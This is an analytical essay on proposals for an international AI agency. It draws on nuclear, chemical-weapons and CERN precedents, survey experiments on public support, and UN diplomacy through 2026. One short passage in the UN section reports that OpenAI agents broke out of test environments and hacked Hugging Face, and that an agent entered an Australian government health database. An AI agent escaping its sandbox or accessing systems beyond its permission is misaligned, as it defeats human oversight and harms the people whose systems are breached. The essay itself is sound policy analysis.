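Brundage wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the bombing of Iran. He thinks an AI agency would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for sticking to the facts. In his view, the IAEA largely has that reputation and comparable access to nuclear sites, but these did not prevent a war. He still supports an AI agency, but concludes that it would not be enough to resolve a conflict in which one country wants something that others find threatening.

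He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, a question on which the United States and Israel apparently disagreed. With AI, inspectors might easily monitor the ten largest data centres but struggle to monitor the top thousand, or fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it was slowing down research.

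The 2016 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb if it decided to build one, which gave other governments time to negotiate. Brundage says nobody knows the equivalent time for AI, which could be months or, conceivably, hours. This could undermine even an agency with excellent inspectors. He also argues that AI's supply chain should be easier to monitor, since there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. That comparison is rather loose, because it sets suppliers against countries that already have the weapon.

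Wasil draws three lessons from Iran and the chemical weapons cases: international inspectors provide valuable information, enforcement depends heavily on the great powers, and compliance is unlikely to stay constant. He therefore sees an AI agreement as a way to gain time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, rather than as a permanent barrier. He wrote before the bombing, when the Iran deal could still be described as weakened but not dead. Events since then make his lessons about enforcement and compliance look stronger, but they also make 50 years look optimistic.

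Neither writer treats Iran as a reason to give up on an agency, and Brundage thinks it plausible that keeping the deal would have avoided the crisis. Someone with less faith in institutions could conclude from the same facts that the effort should go into defence or deterrence instead. The case can't settle that disagreement, because nobody knows what Iran would have done without inspectors.

### The chemical weapons inspectors

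The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has broader powers on paper than the IAEA. It checks that members comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all members, including the great powers. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection", which Wasil says can begin within 12 hours of notice.

In a major success, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, a task that ended in 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its own. Most of those weapons belonged to the United States and Russia, so this is a rare case of great powers disarming under international inspection. But both had already decided that they could do without chemical weapons, and it would be harder to persuade them that they could do without advanced AI.

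Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up the stocks it declared, but its forces kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia blocked harsher measures against its ally in the Security Council.

In 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but Wasil reports that the OPCW opened no official investigation. An inspectorate's legal powers have little effect if its members are unwilling to use them against a great power.

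The OPCW's record therefore gives some reason to trust inspection in general but also to doubt enforcement. The doubts about enforcement matter more for AI, because an agency would most need to restrain the United States and China, and both can veto penalties in the Security Council.

### CERN's founding

CERN is probably the most successful case in this history, but its founders had an easier task. According to an informal account by Seifert, a blogger who wants a CERN for AI, the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared European laboratory in December 1949, and the 12 founding states had ratified its convention within five years. Niels Bohr doubted that a project of that size was feasible, and the British wondered whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

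Seifert gives much of the credit for CERN to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who wanted to keep the military out of science and give talented Europeans a reason not to leave. The American physicist Isidor Rabi took the idea to UNESCO in 1950, and Seifert believes the United States helped because it wanted to bring West Germany back into Europe and slow the spread of nuclear weapons there. The motives are less certain than the dates, since the account is, by Seifert's own description, a patchwork of inferences from about 20 hours of research.

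Governments could join CERN without stopping anything they were already doing. CERN did not need to inspect its members, because a country that built its own accelerator would not have endangered the others. The Soviet Union and its allies founded a separate laboratory at Dubna in 1956, and this did not harm CERN. A shared laboratory for superintelligence, by contrast, would have failed at its main purpose if a rival founded a second one.

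CERN's long record supports the case for the public research centre that Hoos and Irgens want, but gives little support to the case for a laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. If Seifert is right that American support helped CERN get started, the record may also be weaker evidence than Europeans assume for a laboratory meant to catch up with the United States.

### How people choose their cases

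Both sides can find support in the mixed historical record. *Cold War to Code War*, from Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, cites the Baruch Plan as a warning that countries resist giving up sovereignty. It cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some of their nuclear weapons, as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate. Both lessons are reasonable. But if the campaign treats failures only as reasons to design the next treaty better, and successes as evidence that treaties work, no historical case could make it less confident.

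A sovereigntist can do the same in reverse, citing Iran and Syria as evidence that inspectors achieve little and arguing that the destruction of the chemical stockpiles shows only that governments give up what they no longer want. The claim about the stockpiles may well be true, but it is selective to explain away every success while taking the failures at face value.

An agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain the strongest states, cover something they regard as important to their security, and let foreigners verify compliance. A fairer choice of historical cases would start from these requirements, but few past agreements meet all three. CERN meets none of them, the Montreal Protocol didn't limit anything vital to security, and the IAEA mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons.

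The missile treaty that Reagan signed in 1987 is a closer precedent for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's bases without a standing international agency. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it. It is encouraging evidence that two rivals can maintain an agreement for three decades, but it lends little support to a global body. It is also only one case, and missiles are much easier to count than improvements in algorithms.

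### States that would have complied anyway

The fact that most members keep a treaty does not show that it changed their behavior, because governments choose which treaties to join and often join the ones they already meant to keep. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* identifies this as perhaps the hardest obstacle to measuring what treaties do. Researchers cannot assign treaties to countries at random, as they would assign a drug in a medical trial.

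A hypothetical example shows how a treaty that has no effect can appear highly successful. Suppose 60 states would keep a certain rule without any treaty and 40 would not. A treaty containing the rule is signed by 54 of the willing states and 6 of the unwilling ones. If it changes nobody's behaviour, 54 of its 60 members (90%) will keep the rule, compared with 6 of the 40 states outside it (15%).

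Suppose 90% of a treaty's members would comply without it, and the treaty persuades half of the rest to change. Compliance rises only to 95%, although the treaty has succeeded with half of the states it needed to influence. A high compliance rate can therefore obscure a treaty's real effect, as well as suggest an effect where there is none.

Political scientists disagree about how much treaties change what governments do. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain currency payments tended to follow it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the rule had mostly attracted governments that were likely to comply anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can both attract willing states and hold them to their promise when they are later tempted to break it. It also disputes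 von Stein's statistical method and argues that selection explains little of the difference between her results and Simmons's.

Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that if a country's behaviour was already improving before it joined a treaty, a careless analysis will credit the treaty. The statistical point is sound, though it suits Posner's general outlook, since he and Goldsmith have argued that international law has little influence of its own.

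Selection may also explain one of the odder results in Hoffman's review. Treaties seemed to have their largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller ones after ratification and none after they came into force. Hoffman thinks the negotiations themselves influence governments. Governments may also sign when they are already changing their policies, in which case the improvement would coincide with signing without the treaty causing it.

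The finding on enforcement has a similar weakness, because states also choose which treaties have penalties. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* discusses research by Skodvin and Hovi, who conclude that the United States favours enforcement when it expects to gain a lot and give up little. Heritage finds this reasonable but incomplete. If other countries behave the same way, penalties will mostly appear in treaties that their members already wanted to work. Adding the same penalties to an AI treaty that China or the United States disliked might only keep that country from joining.

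Because governments choose which treaties to join, a treaty can look worse than it is as well as better. If repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the praise, members will have poor records that the treaties did not cause. This could account for some of the apparent harm from the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

Inspection is still useful when states already intend to comply, because other states can't see their intentions. South Africa decided for its own reasons to dismantle its six nuclear bombs, and joined the NPT in 1991. IAEA inspectors could then check that its nuclear material was accounted for, which South Africa's word alone could not have established. An AI inspectorate might similarly be most useful between governments that want to slow AI development but don't trust each other to do it.

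A long list of members would be much weaker evidence of success. If 150 countries without a frontier AI company joined an agreement not to train superintelligence, nearly all of them would comply, since they couldn't have trained it anyway.

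## Surveys and survey experiments on who supports international control of AI

The historical record can support either trust or distrust of international bodies, so it cannot explain why a particular person holds one view or the other. Surveys can help by testing which attitudes predict support for international control of AI. So far, that support is more clearly associated with people's views of international cooperation than with their views of AI, though few surveys have measured both. The average respondent only mildly prefers international AI rules to national ones.

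### A choice between national and international rules

The most useful evidence comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, who surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choices.

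Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. For example, a respondent might compare national rules developed by governments to protect safety with international rules developed by technology firms to promote innovation.

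Respondents chose safety proposals 12.5 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, but international proposals only 2.9 points more often than national ones. Both gaps varied a good deal between countries.

| Country | Preference for safety over innovation (points) | Preference for international over national rules (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| Britain | 22.2 | 3.4 |
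| China | 1.3 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 7.0 |
| United States | 16.8 | 0.4 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 |

Chance could explain the small safety preferences in China and India, and the American figure for international rules.

In three sevenths of the pairs, both proposals applied at the same level, so the level could not affect the choice. In the other four sevenths, the international proposal won about 52.6% of the time:

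50% + (2.9 / 2) × (7 / 4) ≈ 52.6%

By the same calculation, safety beat innovation about 61% of the time. Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and international rules scored only 0.06 points higher than national ones. Both kinds scored above the midpoint on average, so many people who preferred one could probably accept the other.

Support for international rules was weakest in China and the United States, the countries an AI agency would most need to restrain. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, although their government promotes an international AI organisation, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with opinion on trade, which tends to follow a country's competitive position. Americans did care about safety, so people who want AI to be safe do not necessarily want international rules. Indian respondents showed almost the reverse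 pattern.

The preference for international rules also varied with the use of AI, from 5.0 points for warfare to 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. The same people judged all three uses, so their general outlook cannot explain the difference. But the reason may not be specific to AI, since most people would presumably see a stronger case for international rules on landmines than on office equipment.

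### Views of cooperation and fear of AI

Before seeing any proposals, respondents said how far they agreed that their country should work with others to solve global problems, even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. Those who agreed, the internationalists, clearly preferred international AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg registered this prediction in advance, so they did not find the link by trying comparisons until one showed an effect.

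Respondents also said whether they saw AI as more of an opportunity or a risk to society. Those who saw a risk preferred safety to innovation much more strongly than those who saw an opportunity, but the two groups differed less on whether they wanted national or international rules. On the prediction test, this suggests that general outlook matters more than fear of AI in the choice between national and international rules.

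The experiment found no sign that international rules attract people more when the purpose is safety than when it is innovation. Combining safety with international rules changed a proposal's chance of winning by −0.4 points beyond the separate effects of the two features, which is indistinguishable from zero. If people wanted international rules because they thought national ones couldn't keep AI safe, the combination should have raised that chance. The experiment combined the features at random, so this result does not depend on comparing different kinds of people.

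Internationalism also correlated more strongly with support for regulating AI at all (0.23) than perceived risk did (0.11), where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both correlations are weak, but the second understates the role of perceived risk because its relationship with support doesn't follow a straight line. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on a seven-point scale of support than people who saw it as an opportunity, and people in the middle scored lower than either group.

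Internationalists saw slightly less risk in AI than other people did, with a correlation of −0.09. This does not support the idea that they exaggerate the danger because they favor international control. It does not test solution aversion, however, because respondents rated the risk before anyone proposed a solution to them.

The link between internationalism and support for international AI rules is less informative than it looks. Respondents who have just agreed that countries should solve global problems together may choose international AI rules a few minutes later partly to be consistent. The two questions also measure nearly the same opinion, first in general and then about AI.

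The question about risk was also vague. Someone may think AI is very risky because it could take their job, a problem that a national government could deal with. A stronger AI-specific reason to support an international body would be the belief that a system built in one country could harm people in another, or that inspectors could find the data centres where companies train such systems. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about either belief, so either could still explain some people's answers.

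The survey also does not show that internationalism causes people to prefer international AI rules. The researchers could randomly assign a proposal's features but not people's attitudes, so something else, such as having lived abroad, might make people both more internationalist and more favourable to such rules.

Left-right ideology hardly affected any of the choices. The researchers measured ideology by asking about equal incomes, public ownership and how far governments should provide for people, so the result suggests that economic views matter little here. Nationalism could still matter a good deal, as the answers to the sovereignty question imply.

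People with more confidence in the UN preferred international rules only slightly more than others did, perhaps because many people who like international cooperation don't think of the UN when they read about rules at an "international level".

### What kind of international body people prefer

People who want international rules may still disagree about who should write and enforce them. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv present early results from a conjoint experiment run in summer 2024 with 45,135 people in Britain, China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The proposals were all international, but varied in how many countries would take part (40, 80, 120 or 160), who would write the agreement, how strongly it would bind members, and which problem it would address.

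Respondents most favored broad participation. In all six countries, they also preferred a UN-led agreement to one led by the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil. They strongly supported some forms of enforcement.

Several plans for an AI agency don't match these preferences. Scher and colleagues would give most of the power to the United States and China, and Belfield expects an agency to begin with US allies. Hoffman's review of treaties also suggested that agreements work better when few countries negotiate them. Respondents may have assumed that 160 countries would achieve more than 40, without considering what it would take to get so many governments to agree. The experiment therefore shows what people prefer when broad participation appears to have no drawbacks.

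When asked to rank their concerns, respondents most often mentioned autonomous weapons and job losses, but proposals for agreements to protect personal data attracted more support. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may expect governance to work better for data. If so, support for international rules depends partly on whether people think the rules would work, which a survey measuring only fear would not show.

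An average can also hide opposite reactions. SciPod, which summarises academic research, describes an experiment by Bernd Schlipphak, Constantin Schäfer and Oliver Treib with 12,000 people in Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Spain. The researchers measured cosmopolitan identity by asking where people felt at home, with answers ranging from one specific place to anywhere in the world. This feeling of belonging differs from cosmopolitanism as a moral view, although the two probably often go together.

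Each participant rated eight descriptions of how an international organisation might decide on a policy. Requiring member states to carry out the organisation's decisions raised support for it among people with a strong cosmopolitan identity and lowered support among those with a weak one. The first group also preferred majority voting, while the second wanted each country to have a veto, though this difference was smaller. Both groups reacted similarly to greater transparency and effectiveness.

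The experiment was about the EU, not an AI body, but its results probably apply to an AI agency with binding powers. Strengthening the agency could please its supporters and turn doubters into opponents, while average support changes little. A milder agency such as Chesterman and Hall's might divide people less.

Because the researchers varied the organisation's powers at random, they can show that binding authority caused these reactions. But people who feel at home anywhere in the world may also differ from others in other ways, such as being richer or better educated, so the researchers cannot show that this feeling made them react differently.

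### Support for a world government

If general outlook matters so much, attitudes toward international authority outside AI are also relevant. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They randomly assigned respondents to read different descriptions of a world government, then asked whether they supported the one described.

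| Description of the world government | Support, counting each country equally |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Democratic | 67% |
| Deals with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace | 66% |
| Democratic and deals with those global issues | 69% |

Either reassurance alone raised support by nearly 20 points, and adding the second made little further difference. But the description of global issues combined a purpose for the world government with a promise that national governments would keep control of everything else. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two, so the promise to limit the world government's powers may have mattered more than the mention of climate change.

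In 2021, Ghassim and Pauli also tested a version that named the COVID-19 pandemic as the global issue. It drew 64% support, close to the 66% for the older list of problems, even though the pandemic was affecting everyone's life at the time. The comparison is rough because the figures come from partly different countries, but it suggests that many people who accept a global authority for one serious problem would accept it for another. A version about AI might well attract similar support, in which case we would learn little from the result about people's views on AI.

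The United States was the only country where a majority rejected every version. Among Americans who gave an opinion, only 30% supported a world government when the question didn't describe it, and 45% supported the version that was both democratic and focused on global issues. Nearly a third of Americans gave no answer. Support also tended to be lower in richer, freer and more powerful countries, although these are correlations. The lack of American enthusiasm for international AI rules therefore fits an older pattern and doesn't need an explanation specific to AI.

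China fits less well. About 71% of Chinese respondents supported the democratic world government focused on global issues, but in the later AI experiment they preferred national rules, perhaps because China is a leading AI power. The questions were also very different. The world government question offered no alternative, which made it easy to express support, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents tended to rate every proposal highly. Their experiment required a choice, so it is probably the better guide to what Chinese respondents prefer.

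### Trust in whoever would be in charge

Public support for an actual agency could depend on its name, the location of its headquarters and its leading members. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a median of 53% of adults across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

People's trust in the EU to regulate AI largely followed their view of the EU. In Poland, 61% of those with a favourable view of the EU trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Germany, the figures were 43% among supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD and 78% among everyone else. The EU is the strongest existing example of an authority above the state that regulates AI, though it is not global. These results are therefore the most direct signs that people's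 general outlook shapes their confidence in such an authority.

Left and right also differed in how much they trusted the EU and the United States on AI, though not in whether they preferred national or international rules when no government or body was named. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trusted the EU on AI, compared with 61% on the right. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% on the left. Answers to an abstract question about international rules may therefore understate how much people would disagree about a real agency, especially one led by a government some of them dislike.

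People who were concerned about AI also tended to put less trust in its potential regulators. In Greece, 62% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. Pew Research Center found a similar pattern for trust in the United States, China and people's own countries. In the seven-country experiment, too, people who thought AI risky had less confidence in their government and in technology firms. This should worry supporters of an agency, because the people who most want AI controlled may be the ones who least trust the available regulators.

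*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) compared parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in each country trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between. Those who supported international cooperation or thought AI would benefit society tended to trust a wide range of actors more, including the rival government.

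This is further evidence that outlook matters, but it may reflect a general tendency to trust institutions rather than internationalism in particular. In the seven-country survey, the strongest correlation among the attitudes measured (0.44) was between confidence in government and confidence in technology companies, though many people would expect the two to compete for trust. Someone who trusts the American government, the Chinese government and Google more than their neighbours do may have no view about sovereignty.

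The best evidence that views of AI can favour international control comes from a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 48% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 10 out of 10, the highest possible score. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who chose another option, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership.

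The analysis estimated how each attitude changed the odds of choosing a particular institution instead of "none of the above". If the estimated coefficient for one extra point on the ten-point scale is *β*, somebody who answers 10 instead of 5 has their odds multiplied by:

e^(5β)

For a multinational partnership, *β* for the importance of monitoring was 0.208, so the odds were about 2.8 times as high. The table gives the same calculation for other institutions and for worry about China leading the world in AI.

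| Choice | Importance of monitoring AI | Worry about Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 2.8 times | 0.8 times (no clear effect) |
| Public-private partnership | 1.1 times (no clear effect) | 1.2 times (no clear effect) |
| US government | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| Private firms | 0.6 times | 1.7 times |

People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, and this link was stronger than the one with choosing the US government. People who worried more about China were more likely to choose American institutions. These estimates control for age, income, sex and the importance people attached to American leadership, but not for their general view of international cooperation, and internationalists may be keener on monitoring. Wanting oversight is also different from believing a particular fact about AI, and may come from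 liking regulation in general.

The question was also about who should "manage and operate" advanced AI. A multinational partnership that operates AI is closer to a shared laboratory than to an inspectorate, so the survey is probably better evidence about a "CERN for AI" than about an "IAEA for AI". Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a sign that people had no opinion, but some respondents may have trusted none of these institutions with such systems.

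Older surveys suggest that experts and the public trust different institutions. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and reported in 2019 that the public had most confidence in university researchers and the US military to develop AI. Zhang, Dafoe and others later surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers and reported in 2021 that these respondents had a good deal of trust in international and scientific organisations, including the UN and CERN, to shape AI in the public interest, but little trust in national militaries.

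Both surveys took place before ChatGPT and before most proposals for an AI agency, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers who trusted CERN or the UN were probably relying on what they already thought of these organisations, since they had no detailed plan for inspecting data centres to judge at the time. Many scientists have good reasons to admire CERN.

The seven-country experiment provides newer evidence about elites, though not about AI experts. Respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs did not clearly differ from others in their views on national versus international rules. They cared less than others about safety and more about having governments write the rules. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that international AI rules appeal mainly to a global elite.

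### Opinions after hearing the arguments

Most of these respondents had probably never thought about an international AI agency before someone asked them. Their answers are stated preferences, which may change when people hear about the drawbacks. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring informed judgement. In February 2024 they gave 3,610 registered American voters a briefing, then arguments for and against each policy, before asking for a decision. Experts on both sides had reviewed the text.

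The proposed international agency would inspect countries' large AI projects to check that they followed agreed rules. Member countries would have to accept these inspections and disclose information. After the arguments, 77% of voters wanted the United States to work toward a treaty on these terms, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

Support for a new federal agency for AI was 68% among Republicans and 81% among Democrats, the same 13-point gap as for the international agency. If Republicans had objected strongly to giving up sovereignty, the gap should have been wider for the international agency. However, the two agencies had different jobs, and the briefing linked only the international one to AI that humans might lose control of. Fear of losing control may have offset some people's dislike of international bodies.

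The 77% figure is also less impressive given that voters approved all nine AI policies in the survey, with support ranging from 72% to 86%. They may have been ready to accept almost any AI regulation described in reasonable terms. The respondents had also signed up to take online surveys, and weighting can't correct for every way they differ from other voters.

The briefing probably affected the answers, but nobody can tell by how much, because every respondent received it and there was no randomly assigned control group. The briefing cited a survey in which more than half of AI experts saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and it also noted that other experts considered such fears unrealistic. Respondents also didn't have to consider the hardest details, such as Chinese inspectors in American data centres, and supporting negotiations for a treaty is a smaller commitment than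 accepting the terms that result.

Results also depend on the question asked. In a July 2023 poll cited in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), American voters who read arguments for both national and international regulation of AI preferred international regulation by 41% to 24%. The seven-country experiment found no clear American preference two and a half years later. Opinion may have changed as rivalry with China grew, but the two surveys also differed in wording and method, so they do not establish a trend.

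Many people also apparently want international cooperation on AI but do not expect it to succeed. Dreksler and colleagues cite one poll in which 64% of British adults thought governments internationally were doing too little to regulate AI, and another in which 58% doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety. Most surveys would count people who hold both views as supporters of international control, although they might be no more confident than sovereigntists that an AI agency would work.

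A survey experiment could examine why people have confidence in an international AI agency. Researchers could tell some respondents that training frontier AI requires enormous data centres that inspectors can find, and tell others that developers are learning to train it without them. Both groups would then estimate how likely the agency would be to detect cheating and how likely governments would be to act on it. The information about data centres should change the first estimate. If it also changed the second, respondents would probably be reacting to a general impression of how promising the agency sounded.

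## How governments have acted on AI at the United Nations

Governments' actions at the United Nations are a different kind of evidence from survey answers. Speeches are easy to make, but a vote or an agreement commits a government at least slightly, and other governments can hold it to that commitment. Since 2023, UN members have set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue, neither of which can require a state to do anything, but they have not set up an agency. The United States rejects global governance of AI and China supports it, yet in September 2026 the two agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents.

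### How the UN got a panel and a Dialogue

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* reports that speakers wanted governments to respond urgently. Guterres, who addressed the meeting, already supported the idea of an agency like the IAEA, but later negotiations produced something much weaker.

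In September 2024, an advisory body that Guterres had appointed recommended a scientific panel, similar to the one on climate change, and a regular policy dialogue between governments. The advisers also considered an agency with powers to monitor states, verify compliance and enforce rules. They did not recommend creating one yet, but thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

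Governments promised the panel and the Dialogue that same month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. Spain and Costa Rica then led many months of talks, and the General Assembly approved both bodies by consensus in August 2025, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Dialogue does not cover military AI. Many governments stressed their sovereignty and their right to shape the panel, while many Western states wanted independent experts to run it. Since governments disagreed this much over who would write reports, they would probably have found it far harder to agree on who could inspect a data centre, even without American opposition.

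Consensus means only that no government asked for a vote, so some governments may still be quite reluctant. The General Assembly did vote in February 2026, when it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Paraguay has no frontier AI company to protect, so it was probably siding with the United States or expressing a general distrust of UN bodies.

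The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In a report presented there, the panel argued that governments need scientific evidence about AI but may have to act before the evidence is clear. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the panel's work. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) also reports on the consultations before the session, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computers, skills and regulators) first, while most other groups put safety first.

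Judging by that ranking, many governments seem to have gone to Geneva mainly to get a share of the technology, rather than out of fear of AI. An agency that spread the benefits of AI as well as inspecting it, as Belfield proposed, might therefore attract more members than one that only inspected.

Both bodies are also temporary. The panel has a three-year mandate, and the Dialogue has only one more session, in New York in May 2027, unless governments extend it.

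### The Security Council and Bridgetown

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council met to discuss the dangers of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting. The Council had discussed AI before, but never with that focus.

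Shortly before the meeting, the UN's panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

The invited experts made fairly modest requests. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman wanted common standards for measuring AI's capabilities and risks, and secure channels for governments and engineers to share warnings. This was again much less than the inspectorate he had proposed in 2023, although he told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important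 decisions (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Governments disagreed more openly in the Security Council discussion that the Xinhua reporters 尚 and 谭 (2026) describe in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The French foreign minister said that AI's capabilities should not develop faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, and called for common rules and a global mechanism under the UN. Britain's foreign secretary emphasised safety and openness from companies. Russia also wanted people to stay in control of AI, but said that each state should choose its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. The American delegate said that rapid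 progress was no reason to pause.

The Council's members had shown little agreement on AI before this. At the end of 2025, only four of the 15, all European, signed a joint statement on AI and security, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. A binding version of the French proposal would also have to avoid a veto from the United States, China or Russia.

At the summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November, Guterres returned to the full UN membership and asked for a framework with independent oversight within a year. That will be difficult because the Dialogue's one remaining session falls halfway through the period and Guterres leaves in December, before the deadline. His successor takes office in January 2027, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?*.

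The candidates to succeed him as Secretary-General included Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, who knows better than most diplomats what inspectors can do and what happens when a government keeps them out. The Secretary-General has broad influence over the UN's agenda, but only the member states can create an agency, pay for it and let its inspectors in.

### What the United States objects to

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has stated the American position on three occasions. In September 2025, the day before the launch of the Dialogue, he told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He called existential risk an "ideological fixation" and grouped it with concerns about climate and social equity. CSIS reports that no other country opposed the UN's efforts in this way.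 The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed the speech and interpreted it as meaning that the UN would not dictate American AI policy.

Kratsios made the fullest case in New Delhi in February 2026, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). The table divides the speech's main claims by whether they depend on facts about AI.

| Claim | Does it depend on facts about AI? |
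|---|---|
| An "atmosphere of fear" could leave AI's benefits unrealised | Yes, because it assumes that the benefits are large and the dangers exaggerated |
| No country can build all of its AI alone | Yes, because it depends on how complicated the supply chain is |
| Central control, in the name of safety, could help tyrants | Partly, because AI could make an old danger worse |
| Rules aimed at speculative risks protect established companies | Hardly, because people say the same about banking and medicines |
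| Governance must be local because people's needs differ | No |
| Bureaucracy and central control prevent progress | No |
| International efforts are either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination | No |

The claims about fear and lost innovation are arguments against any heavy regulation of AI, since a frightened national regulator could hold back AI just as an international one could. Kratsios's case against global governance in particular depends on the claims in the last three rows, which would apply equally well to an international fisheries agency. The American objection is therefore partly about AI, but its objections to international bodies in particular are mostly not specific to AI.

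His main comparison has the same weakness. He warned that AI could end up like nuclear power, which the world left largely unused for decades. But national governments and electricity companies decided not to build reactors, while the IAEA, the international body in his comparison, has promoted nuclear energy since it was founded.

The administration also made a more specific complaint about international bodies in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, saying that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Someone could share that worry without disliking the UN in general, though people also complain about Chinese influence in bodies that have nothing to do with AI.

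Kratsios also used the speech to promote American AI exports. He said that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States, and he announced loans and other help for poorer countries to import American AI. A government whose companies already have most of the foreign customers has little reason to want new international rules. He promised buyers of American infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." However, Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government delayed the release of an Anthropic frontier model, many of Washington's partners were seeking reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

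In June 2026 Helberg, the under secretary of state, left more room for cooperation. He said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries against cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, he called these "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination" and added that the administration had not yet decided what to do about them. He distinguished particular harms that governments can already see from general authority over a technology. That distinction would exclude most proposals for an AI agency, which are meant to prevent disasters that have not happened yet.

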